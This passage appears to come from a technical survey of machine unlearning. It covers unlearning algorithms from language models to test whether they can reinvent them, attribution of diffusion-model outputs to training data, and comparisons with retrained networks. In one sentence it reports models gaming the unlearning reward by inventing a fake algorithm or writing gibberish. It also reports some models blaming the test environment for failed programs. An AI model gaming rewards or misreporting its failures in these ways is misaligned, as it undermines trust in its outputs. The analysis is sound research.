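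Yang also wants the experimenter to check that $T$ has been removed. One check is to ask the model for $T$ indirectly or in different words. Another is to look for traces of $T$ in the internal representations, as amnesic probing does, and a third is to test whether a little further training brings it back.

Yang reports no experiments, but suggests starting with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which finds a word in a text without going back over letters it has already read. He expects success to show that the model constructs knowledge, and failure to show that it depends on stored fragments. But success would show this only if the algorithm had been completely removed, and failure only if the removal had damaged nothing else.

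### Where the forget-closure ends

Dijkstra's algorithm shows how hard it is to decide what belongs in the closure. It finds the shortest routes from one place to all others, if no road has a negative length. Suppose that roads of length 10 and 5 lead from place 1 to places 2 and 3, and that a road of length 2 leads from 3 to 2. The algorithm gives places 2 and 3 provisional distances of 10 and 5. It picks the nearest unfinished place, 3, and treats its distance as final. It then checks whether going through 3 shortens any other route, and replaces the 10 for place 2 with 5 + 2 = 7. With $N$ places this takes $N$ rounds of at most about $N$ steps each, so the running time grows as $N^2$, written $O(N^2)$.

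The closure has to include the name "Dijkstra" and its misspellings, as well as A*, a well-known extension of the algorithm. It also has to include the algorithm's uses, such as route planning, because a question about routes can elicit the method. Finally, it has to include a lot of code, much of which never mentions Dijkstra.

Related algorithms are harder to classify. Prim's algorithm finds the shortest set of roads that connects every place. Its loop is almost identical to that of Dijkstra's algorithm, except that it compares only the length of the last road, $w$, instead of the whole distance from the start, $d(u) + w$. A model that retains Prim's algorithm can reach Dijkstra's by changing that one expression. But removing Prim's algorithm as well would deprive the model of something Dijkstra had, since he published solutions to both problems in the same 1959 paper.

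Yang's definition sets no limit on how much to remove. Taken literally, it removes every chain of reasoning that leads to $T$. Any provable theorem can be derived from the axioms, so the model would have nothing left to derive $T$ from. The experimenter has to decide which premises the model can fairly keep, and a success shows only that the model can derive $T$ from those premises.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) sets out a test in which a model unlearns one set of paraphrased questions about a scientific claim and then answers another set, worded differently. If the model still answers the second set correctly, unlearning has removed certain wordings but not the claim. The retain set includes the earlier findings that the paper cites, whereas Yang would remove any of them that lead to the claim.

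### How the experiment removed an algorithm

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran such an experiment, which they say they conceived independently of Yang's proposal. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered ten algorithms, and a later revision covers twenty. The revision uses three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B write long reasoning before they answer.

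The unlearning has two stages. In the first, the researchers replace the algorithm's name in a question with a random string and record the model's answer, usually that it doesn't recognise the name. They delete any line that mentions the algorithm, put the real name back and train the model on the result. The model thus learns to answer, in its own style, that it doesn't recognise the algorithm.

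The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its answers. The model writes several answers to each question about the algorithm, and another language model acts as judge. An answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

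$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If one of four answers earns the reward, it gets a value of about 1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first. If all four earn nothing, there is no difference to learn from. That happened in early trials, which is why the researchers added the first stage. A retain set of coding and mathematics problems limits the damage to other abilities.

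The forget set contains questions about the algorithm and about the problems it solves. In the first version, the researchers made every answer begin with a claim to remember the algorithm, so the model couldn't pass just by learning to open with a refusal. Early models earned the reward in other ways, such as making up a "Voros algorithm" or writing gibberish.

In the first version, the judge also gave zero to an answer that never named Dijkstra but described a heap (a structure that keeps the smallest item on top) ordered by current shortest distance. The judge treated the description as leaked knowledge, and a model that had worked out the idea on the spot would have received the same score. The training may therefore discourage both recall and derivation, even though the experiment goes on to test derivation.

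The judge checked the removal by looking for knowledge of the algorithm in the models' responses to multiple-choice and open questions. The forgetting rate is the share of questions on which it found none. This rate averaged 96% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 94% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90% for Gemma, and was lowest for Dijkstra's algorithm on all three. It covers a topic more broadly than FUR's efficacy, which is based on the probability of a single sentence. However, the models had just been trained to say they didn't know, and the multiple-choice questions published with the first version include the option "I am not sure", so a high forgetting rate doesn't show that the algorithm is gone from the weights.

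### What the models recovered

Zhao and colleagues then gave each unlearned model a programming problem that the missing algorithm solves. The model could run code, and it succeeded if its program passed the tests within a time limit. The researchers wrote eight versions of each problem and ran 128 attempts at each of three hint levels: no hint, a general idea, and step-by-step instructions in words. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the general idea was to keep selecting the unvisited place that seems closest to the start.

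Each cell gives the percentage of successful attempts for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma, in that order:

| Algorithm | No hint | General idea | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of consecutive numbers) | 96.1 / 82.8 / 98.4 | 96.1 / 82.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 75.0 / 99.2 |
| Huffman (compact codes) | 93.8 / 0.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 24.2 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 81.2 / 100.0 |
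| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 55.5 / 8.6 / 88.3 | 70.3 / 35.9 / 95.3 | 85.9 / 50.0 / 100.0 |
| Euclid (greatest common divisor) | 37.5 / 1.6 / 37.5 | 58.6 / 0.0 / 40.6 | 86.7 / 87.5 / 67.2 |
| Bellman–Ford (routes with negative lengths) | 22.7 / 0.0 / 34.4 | 41.4 / 83.6 / 81.2 | 96.1 / 87.5 / 96.1 |
| Prim (cheapest connecting network) | 0.0 / 0.0 / 3.1 | 10.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 87.5 / 93.8 |
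| Moore vote (majority item in a list) | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 5.5 / 3.1 | 100.0 / 43.8 / 87.5 |
| KMP (word search) | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 / 3.1 | 56.2 / 31.2 / 85.9 |
| Hierholzer (route using every road once) | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.7 / 18.8 / 13.3 |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 0.0 / 88.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 30.1 / 6.6 / 35.2 | 38.8 / 13.3 / 40.5 | 72.5 / 46.6 / 73.2 |

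Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model, and no model recovered the other nine. Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length could solve almost all the problems. A model that failed all 128 attempts might still be able to succeed. If its true success rate were 1%, it would have a 28% chance of failing 128 independent attempts.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models recover simple algorithms and miss those that need a less obvious idea. Difficulty ratings from Luogu, a programming practice site, support this. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 and none of the six rated 4 to 7.

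But difficulty can't explain why Gemma recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of attempts and Prim's in 3%. The two loops are nearly identical, and Prim's comparison is simpler. The models may have retained more of Dijkstra's algorithm, which would fit its low forgetting rate, or unlearning may have made them avoid the ideas behind Prim's.

Even the problems without a hint state the required running time, so the model knows that a fast enough algorithm exists, which an inventor wouldn't. All three models still failed to reinvent Strassen's algorithm, although the 7 in its target of $O(n^{\log_2 7})$ reveals nearly all of the idea. The obvious way to multiply two matrices by cutting each into quarters takes eight smaller multiplications, and Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

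The step-by-step hint for Strassen's algorithm lists all seven products and the formulas for combining them, so success with this hint shows that a model can implement the algorithm, not that it can invent it. In the first version, no model succeeded even with this hint until the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking further on the test problem itself, with larger rewards for faster correct programs. They called this a successful reinvention, which overstates the result.

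### A success and a failure

When a program fails, a second copy of the unlearned model, the verifier, reads it and suggests what went wrong. Without the verifier, the models' answers grew shorter from round to round, and some models attributed failures to the testing environment or resubmitted the same code. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse".

In the first version, the verifier raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate over ten algorithms from 9.5% to 21.8%, but the model recovered the same five algorithms with and without it. Using a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the verifier raised the average to 34.8%. That result is weaker evidence of invention, because DeepSeek-V3.2 knows the algorithms and may have passed on part of the answer.

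Zhao and colleagues published two runs on the Dijkstra problem. The successful run took 13 rounds. The model first ruled out the Bellman–Ford algorithm as too slow and tried and failed to recall "the standard O(N^2) algorithm" for the problem. Its first program kept the places in a queue and ran out of time. The verifier attributed this to a slow list operation. After the model replaced that operation, the verifier pointed out that the program was processing each place many times. The model then tried a sorted list, which was also too slow.

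In round 10 the model produced the central idea. If the program always takes the place with the smallest current distance, that distance must be final, since no road has a negative length. The model traced this correctly by hand on a small example, but its code never marked a place as finished, so the code selected the starting place every time. The verifier identified this error, and in round 13 the model added a list of unfinished places and passed.

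The mistake is some evidence that the model derived the algorithm rather than recalling it. Published code for Dijkstra's algorithm normally keeps track of finished places, so a model reciting it from memory would be unlikely to leave that out. But the model was searching for a standard algorithm in round 1, and if its memory of one was only partly suppressed, it could have recalled the code with parts missing.

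The failed run used all 30 rounds. Its first program sorted all the places by distance at every step, which takes $O(N^2 \log N)$ time. This may have been close to the solution, because the algorithm needs only the nearest place, which a single scan of the list can find. But the model abandoned the idea and kept returning to Bellman–Ford and a variant of it. It also raised the concern that the instructions told it not to adapt existing algorithms. In round 30 it submitted its program despite noting that it took $O(N^3)$ time, and suggested that the problem statement contained a mistake.

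### Blocking only the name

The revision adds a test without unlearning. The researchers left the weights unchanged and prevented the model from writing tokens in the algorithm's name. The test included two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Success rates fell by 19–39%, although the models still had all their knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely too heavily on memory. The name may work as a cue, so that once a model has written "Dijkstra", it can easily write the rest of the algorithm. But blocking a word also forces the model to write something else, which could disrupt its reasoning. Blocking equally common names that have nothing to do with the problem would show how much of the drop comes from this disruption.

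The result also makes the main experiment harder to interpret, because unlearning trained the models not to write the name. Some of their failures may come from losing that cue while the algorithm itself remains in the weights.

### What success and failure can mean

The first version assumed that unlearning had fully removed each algorithm, and so took the successes as evidence that the model could genuinely invent. The revision drops that assumption and treats the success rate as an approximate upper bound for a model never trained on the algorithm, since any remaining knowledge should only help.

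That argument leaves out the harm that unlearning can do. Suppose that a model which had never met the algorithm would derive it in a fraction $d$ of attempts. Let $u$ be the fraction that the unlearned model solves with leftover knowledge, and let $h$ be the fraction of derivations that unlearning spoils. If these are independent, the measured success rate is

$$R = u + (1 - u)\,d\,(1 - h).$$

When $h = 0$, $R$ is at least $d$, so the upper bound holds. But if $d = 0.4$, $u = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$, then $R = 0.28$, which is below $d$, and the experiment understates what the model could have derived.

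For most of the algorithms, the results with hints show that unlearning didn't stop the model from being able to write the program or make it refuse the task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct never recovered Bellman–Ford without a hint, but succeeded in 84% of attempts when given the general idea. With step-by-step instructions, its average over all the algorithms was higher than the original model's. Hierholzer's algorithm is an exception, because the models mostly failed even with full instructions. Their failure without hints is therefore poor evidence about whether they can invent it. Because a hint supplies the idea, these tests also can't show whether unlearning has made the model avoid coming up with that idea itself.

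Unlearning may also have damaged the models' other reasoning, but general tests suggest that any such damage was limited. In the first version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score fell from 55.2% to 50.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and from 81.3% to 77.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Another model in that version, Ministral-3-14B, lost ten points on AIME. Damage of this size is too small to explain why a model would always fail a problem it had solved reliably, but it could lower the model's success rate on a hard problem.

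The evidence against leftover knowledge is weaker. For the first version, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, which shouldn't carry over knowledge that the outputs don't show. The copy recovered the same five of ten algorithms, though the success rate fell from 70% to 39% for Gray codes and rose from 65% to 81% for Euclid's algorithm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they can't certify that any algorithm is gone.

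The rates also changed between the two versions of the study. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 22.7% of attempts in the first version and 55.5% in the revision, while its rate for Euclid's algorithm fell from 64.8% to 37.5%. Both versions started with the same model, so the measured rate depends heavily on how the researchers unlearn and test.

Zhao and colleagues could run another control without new training, because they already have a separate unlearned copy of each model for every algorithm. They could give the Dijkstra problem to the copy that unlearned Huffman's algorithm. If that copy solved it as often as the original model, general damage would be an unlikely cause of the failures in the copy that unlearned Dijkstra's. Giving the same problem to the copy that unlearned Prim's would show how much unlearning one algorithm impairs a closely related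 one.

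## Unlearning an output to find the training data behind it

Training-data attribution aims to identify the training examples that a particular output depends on. It might help someone trace a fault in a generated picture to bad data. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) mention that it could also be used to divide royalties among the musicians whose recordings influenced a generated piece of music.

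The direct way to test whether a training example influenced an output is to retrain the model without it and see whether the model still produces the same output. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, studied an image generator trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from the MSCOCO collection. Training one copy took about 16 hours, so retraining it once for each photograph would take more than 200 years, and testing combinations of photographs would take far longer.

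### Reversing the question

The generator is a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to a photograph and the model predicts that noise, with the squared error as its loss. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages.

Unlearning each photograph would be cheaper than retraining without it, but would still take 118,287 separate runs. Wang and colleagues reverse the procedure. They unlearn the generated picture $\hat z$ once, as if it had been a training example, and then measure how much the loss rises on each training photograph $z$:

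$$\tau(z) = L(z, \theta_{-\hat z}) - L(z, \theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_{-\hat z}$ are the weights after unlearning. The picture is supposed to depend most on the photographs with the largest rises.

A first-order calculation shows why this can work. Suppose training has reached a minimum, so that the loss gradients of all $N$ photographs add up to zero. Taking out $z$ leaves a total gradient of $-g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. A Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, then estimates where retraining would end up:

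$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_z.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The loss on the generated picture changes by approximately this step times the picture's own gradient:

$$L(\hat z, \theta_{-z}) - L(\hat z, \theta_0) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_{\hat z}^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

This estimate is called an influence function, and it is the standard gradient attribution for training data. Unlearning the picture instead moves the weights by $\frac{\alpha}{N} H^{-1} g_{\hat z}$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. That changes the loss on the photograph by

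$$L(z, \theta_{-\hat z}) - L(z, \theta_0) \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}\, g_z^\top H^{-1} g_{\hat z}.$$

Apart from $\alpha$, the two results are equal because $H$ is symmetric, so swapping the gradients on either side of $H^{-1}$ doesn't change the product. An update rule with a non-symmetric matrix in place of $H^{-1}$ would not guarantee this equality.

The equality also holds only to first order. For example, suppose a model has one weight, the gradient is 1 for the picture and 2 for the photograph, and each loss has a curvature of 10. If unlearning moves the weight by 0.1 times the gradient, the first-order change in the other image's loss is 0.2 in both directions. With curvature included, unlearning the picture raises the photograph's loss by 0.25, but unlearning the photograph raises the picture's loss by 0.40. Serrà and colleagues therefore describe the link between the two directions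 as a correlation found in experiments, which doesn't establish that the photograph caused the picture.

### Why plain gradient ascent fails

Because gradient ascent can damage unrelated knowledge, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for moving weights that matter to the training data, and minimise

$$-L(\hat z, \theta) + \frac{N}{2} (\theta - \theta_0)^\top F\, (\theta - \theta_0).$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, which stands in for $H$. They keep only its diagonal, which holds the average squared gradient of each weight over the training data. The resulting update is

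$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} F^{-1} \nabla L(\hat z, \theta),$$

so a weight that matters to many photographs moves less. For the MSCOCO model they took a single step, and changed only the matrices that connect the words of the caption to parts of the picture.

Dividing by $F$ can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher values of 100 and 1, and the generated picture has gradients of 10 and 1. Photograph A has gradients of 10 and 0, and photograph B has 0 and 5. Ignoring constant factors, plain gradient ascent gives A a score of 100 and B a score of 5. After the division, A scores 1 and B scores 5. A's only overlap with the picture is on the first weight, which nearly every photograph relies on, so the overlap is poor evidence of a connection specific to A.

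Plain gradient ascent performed at chance in the experiments. With either one step or ten, removing the photographs it selected harmed the picture no more than removing random ones. It did make the model forget the picture, but less specifically than the full method did. When the model generated the picture again, the average squared pixel difference was 0.081 after plain ascent and 0.093 after the full method. Other pictures changed by 0.033 after plain ascent and 0.022 after the full method.

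A variant that divided by $F$ but updated all the weights changed other pictures by 0.039, more than plain ascent did, yet it selected influential photographs almost as well as the full method. Specificity therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the direction of the update seems to matter more than the total damage.

Serrà and colleagues protect the model in another way. They continue ordinary training on the original data while raising the loss on the generated picture, and stop once that loss is close to the loss of an untrained network. They also point out that a diffusion model's loss varies greatly with the noise added to the image, which can hide a small effect of unlearning. They therefore test both models with the same noise and score each training example by the relative change

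$$\frac{L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}}{L_{\text{after}} + L_{\text{before}}},$$

averaged over 100 samples of noise. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. They report that the method clearly outperforms earlier ones on three image datasets.

### Retraining without the selected photographs

To test their attributions, Wang and colleagues generated 110 pictures, and for each one they removed the $K$ highest-scoring photographs from the training set and retrained the generator from scratch. They then measured how much the loss on the picture rose and how much the picture changed when the retrained model generated it from the same noise and caption. Removing the photographs found by a good method should make both changes large. They repeated this for every comparison method, and the MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 GPU-hours.

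CLIP and DINO are networks that turn images into lists of numbers, and the comparison methods based on them use these lists to select the photographs most similar to the picture. TRAK computes influence functions from gradients compressed by random projection and averages the results over several models. D-TRAK replaces the loss in TRAK with the squared size of the model's noise prediction, which works better, though it is unclear why.

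| Method | Loss rise (×0.001): K = 500 | K = 1,000 | K = 4,000 | Pixel difference (×0.01): K = 500 | K = 1,000 | K = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| CLIP similarity | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
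| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning the picture | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

Unlearning produced the largest rise in loss for every $K$, but its lead over D-TRAK is too small to be conclusive. At $K = 500$, the lead is 0.2, and each of the two averages has a standard error of 0.16. D-TRAK did clearly better on pixel difference. Unlearning's lead over CLIP and DINO is more convincing. Removing the 500 photographs that unlearning selected (0.42% of the data) raised the loss as much as removing 57,500 random ones.

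Unlearning and D-TRAK perform similarly. This fits the derivation, in which one small unlearning step gives the same scores as an influence function. The main difference is that the unlearning method measures the new loss directly instead of predicting it from gradients.

Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on 20 versions of Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, each given extra training on one or a few example images. Those examples must have influenced the output, so the correct answer was known. The methods had to find the examples among 100,000 other images. Unlearning did about as well as the best similarity methods when the examples showed an object, and much better when they showed an artist's style.

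### How much retrained models vary

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The test depends on this variation being small. Earlier research found that diffusion models trained independently on the same data turn the same noise into similar pictures. Serrà and colleagues show examples that still look very much alike after retraining without a random 40% of the data.

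Similar pictures aren't identical, however. Removing 500 random photographs and retraining raised the loss by 0.0035, and removing 4,000 raised it by the same amount, so most of this rise probably comes from retraining itself. The original model generated the picture, so any other model is likely to fit it less well.

At $K = 500$, this leaves a rise of about 0.0021 for unlearning, 0.0019 for D-TRAK and 0.0013 for DINO. About 80% of unlearning's pixel difference would also have appeared after random removal, but the rest seems specific to the picture. In a separate check on 40 pictures, removing 4,000 selected photographs instead of 500 raised the difference for the target picture from 0.054 to 0.060, while the difference for unrelated pictures stayed at 0.041.

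Wang and colleagues don't report how much a picture changes when they retrain on all the data with a new random seed, which would directly measure the variation due to chance. They also trained only one model for each combination of picture, method and $K$. The average over 110 pictures can still show that one method works better than another, but readers can't tell from a single retrained model whether a particular picture changed because of the missing photographs or by chance.

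### Unlearning whole groups

People often want to know how much a group of examples, such as one artist's works, contributed to an output. Adding up the scores of individual works can give the wrong answer, because examples can substitute for one another. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead unlearns each group as a whole. It can do this directly, without unlearning the output, because a dataset with ten groups needs only ten unlearned models.

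To unlearn a group, GUDA adds noise to one of its images and trains the model to turn the result into similar images from the other groups. A second term keeps the model's predictions on the remaining data close to the original ones. The score for group $k$ is the resulting drop in the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a lower limit on the log-probability that a model assigns to an image:

$$\text{GUDA}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x; \theta_{\text{full}}) - \text{ELBO}(x; \theta_{\text{without } k}).$$

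Murata and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They trained one model on all the classes and ten more from scratch, each with a different class left out. To equalise the amount of training, they had the full model skip one random class in every pass through the data. They then generated 2,048 pictures with the full model and used the ten retrained models to find which class mattered most to each picture.

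The researchers again compared their method with TRAK and D-TRAK, and also with the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), a variant of influence functions that bases its score on the KL divergence. All three score individual images, so they combined the scores within each class.

| Method | Same top class as retraining | Total time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2:02 |
| DAS | 71.6% | 35:24 |
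| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | under 0:01 |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 30:30 |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 30:58 |
| Retraining | reference | 207:47 |

GUDA was about 100 times as fast as retraining. Its lead over DAS was only about 23 of the 2,048 pictures, so speed is the more important difference between them. TRAK barely beat random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. It had done much better in the MSCOCO test, where it selected individual photographs and averaged over 20 models. GUDA's agreement fell to 61.9% when it used a different unlearning method.

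GUDA has an advantage in this comparison because it computes its scores as the reference does, using the ELBO and the same noise. When Murata and colleagues checked this by estimating the log-probabilities more directly, GUDA's agreement fell to 64.5% and that of DAS to 63.9%. The two versions of the reference agreed on the top class for only 68.3% of the pictures, although both used the same retrained models, so an agreement of 72.7% is better than it looks.

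GUDA's ranking is much less informative below the top class. Its three highest-scoring classes overlapped with the reference's by 47.5% on average, about the same as the 48% expected from a method that always included the right top class and guessed the other two. Either GUDA can't detect the smaller influences, or they are so small that the reference ranking of them is mostly chance. Training a second set of ten models with different random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report doing so.

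A second experiment used a version of Stable Diffusion with extra training on 60 artistic styles, and scored 16 of the styles for each of 320 pictures. GUDA's top style matched the reference's for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity. Each reference model repeated only the extra training, with one style left out, so it may still have retained some information about that style from Stable Diffusion's original training.

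When Murata and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' method of unlearning the generated picture, it agreed with the reference in 4.7% of cases, slightly below the 6.25% expected from guessing. But this was a weak test of the method, because Murata and colleagues scored only 20 of the 400 training images in each style to save time, and they added up scores meant for ranking individual images.

### A baseline dataset made by unlearning

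Influence functions, like removing one example at a time and retraining, can miss the effect of duplicated examples. Suppose a model $f(x) = \theta x$ is trained on two identical examples, each with $x = 1$ and the correct answer $y = 1$. Training gives $\theta = 1$, which fits both perfectly. Retraining without either one still gives $\theta = 1$, because the other remains. The influence function also gives both a score of zero, since each example's loss gradient is zero at $\theta = 1$.

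Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, address this problem by applying the idea behind IG to training data. Their baseline is a dataset with the same inputs but different answers. To find those answers, they unlearn the test example $\hat z$ while limiting the damage to the training data:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta\; -L(\hat z, \theta) + \lambda L(\mathcal{D}, \theta).$$

They then replace each training answer $y_i$ with the unlearned model's prediction $f(x_i, \theta')$, and move gradually back to the real answers:

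$$y_i(t) = t\, y_i + (1 - t)\, f(x_i, \theta'), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each value of $t$ defines a dataset, and a model trained on that dataset has some loss on the test example. The score of a training example is the part of the total change in this loss that comes from changing that example's answer. As in IG, the scores add up to the difference in loss between the two ends of the path.

In the model with two identical examples, let the test example be $x = 1$, $y = 1.2$, and suppose unlearning lowers $\theta$ to 0.5. Both training answers then start at 0.5 and return to 1, and $\theta$ follows. The squared error on the test example falls from 0.49 to 0.04. The two training examples contribute equally to this drop, so each scores −0.225. A negative score means the example reduced the error.

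With squared error, ordinary influence functions are a special case of this method that uses the trained model's own predictions as the baseline answers and takes only one step along the path. An example that the model fits perfectly therefore gets a score of zero.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods by training 5,000 models on random subsets of the data. They added up the scores of the examples in each subset, then computed the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual losses on the test example. The first three rows are for linear regression with 100 training examples, and the last is for a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

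| Task | Integrated Influence | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: training noise 0.1, test noise 1 | 0.859 | 0.856 |
| Regression: training noise 1, test noise 1 | 0.744 | 0.634 |
| Regression: training noise 1, test noise 0.1 | 0.768 | 0.423 |
| MNIST digits | 0.164 | 0.104 |

The methods perform almost equally well when the training data contain little noise, but Integrated Influence does much better in the third row. Saturation may explain part of this gap. When the test answer contains little noise, the model's prediction tends to be close to it, so the squared error is near its minimum and its slope is small. An influence function multiplies by that slope, which then provides little information about larger changes.

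The MNIST result is much weaker. The correlation of 0.164 is about 60% higher than that of influence functions, but it explains less than 3% of the variation in the ranks. The next best method, TracIn, which compares gradients from several stages of training, reached 0.138. Integrated Influence was also only slightly better than influence functions at finding mislabelled digits. It ranked a mislabelled digit above a correctly labelled one 88.5% of the time, compared with 86.9%.

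For classification, Yang and colleagues keep only the correct class's entry in each baseline answer, because the other entries can produce extremely large gradients. The starting point for a digit is the probability $p'_i$ that the unlearned model gives its correct label. The score is then an influence function averaged over the path and multiplied by $1 - p'_i$. A digit therefore scores higher if the model classifies it badly after unlearning the test example, which is close to what Wang and colleagues measure.

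The experiments don't show whether unlearning is the best way to choose the baseline. Yang and colleagues argue that simpler choices, such as setting every answer to the same constant or shuffling the answers, would lengthen the path and increase the error, but don't test these alternatives. UNI's evidence for its unlearned baseline images has the same gap.

### Cost and joint effects

Wang and colleagues unlearned the generated picture in two minutes but took 20 hours to measure the loss on all the training photographs. Attributing one picture therefore took longer than retraining the model once, although one retraining tests only a set of photographs chosen in advance. TRAK and D-TRAK need more preparation and storage because they save a compressed gradient for every photograph, but they can then score each new picture quickly.

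GUDA also does most of its computation in advance. On CIFAR-10, it took 67 minutes to unlearn the ten classes and then 1.6 seconds per picture, compared with 11.6 seconds for DAS. But it can only measure the influence of groups defined beforehand. At the same speed, unlearning each of the 50,000 training pictures separately would take nearly eight months.

Ranking examples by their individual scores can also miss the set of examples that an output depends on. Suppose a generated picture shows a zebra on a skateboard, and the training data contain 1,000 photographs of zebras that score 3 each and 50 of skateboards that score 2 each. The top 500 would all be zebras. Removing them would leave 500 other zebras, so the model could probably still draw the picture, whereas removing the 50 skateboards might prevent it from doing so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't capture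 such interactions between examples.

The same problem can arise with groups. If a model can learn to draw fur from pictures of either cats or dogs, removing one class may change little, and GUDA would give both classes a low score for a picture of a furry animal. Removing both classes at once would reveal the dependence, but even ten classes form 45 pairs, and each pair would need its own unlearned model.

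## Whether an unlearned network matches one that never learned

If a network does worse after someone changes its weights to remove knowledge, the drop may show how the network would behave if it had never learned that knowledge, or only how it behaves after one particular kind of damage. The first interpretation holds only if the unlearned network resembles one retrained without that knowledge. Researchers have tested this mostly on small image classifiers, which are practical to retrain.

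### Two targets for the same forget set

The distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw between untraining and unlearning gives each goal its own target. Let $\mathcal{D}_c$ be all the training examples of the concept that the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ represents. The targets are

$$\text{untraining: } \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f), \qquad \text{unlearning: } \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_c).$$

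Training involves random choices, so each target is a range of possible networks. The two targets are the same if the forget set contains every example of the concept.

A network that was never trained on the forgotten examples may still classify many of them correctly if similar ones remain in its training data. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) deleted half of the couches from the training pictures of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and retrained a network on the rest. It recognised 99.7% of the couches still in its training data and 47.4% of the deleted ones, close to its 49.6% accuracy on couches from the test set, which it had also never seen. An unlearning method that cut accuracy on the deleted couches to zero would therefore fall 47 points below the retrained network.

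Confusing the two targets can make a method look better or worse than it is. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. They also cite a study in which models edited with gradient ascent or NPO, the method that FUR uses, stopped producing the target text but still produced paraphrases of it. That result is a failure if the goal was to remove a fact, but it may be a success if the goal was only to undo training on one sentence.

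The target for unlearning a concept is a network that never learned it, and that network is often impossible to construct. Nobody can list every training example that involves the concept, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a general ability such as edge detection may have no natural set of examples. With a language model, the forget set (the examples used for unlearning) may not come from the training data.

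### When deletion adds a feature

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that a network retrained on less data can learn a feature that the original network never had, so unlearning may require more than taking something away.

In their construction, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each input has three numbers. One is a shortcut, equal to the label multiplied by a constant $c$. The other two are random signs $z_1$ and $z_2$, multiplied by a scale. Neither sign predicts the label alone, but their product does:

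| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut | Product $z_1 z_2$ | Scale of the two signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | $1 - \varepsilon$ | $cy$ | $y$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| Forget set | $\varepsilon$ | $cy$ | $-y$ | $\sqrt{1 - \varepsilon}$ |

The forget set can be as small as one likes, but its signs have a larger scale. Averaged over all the data, the label times the product of the two scaled numbers is

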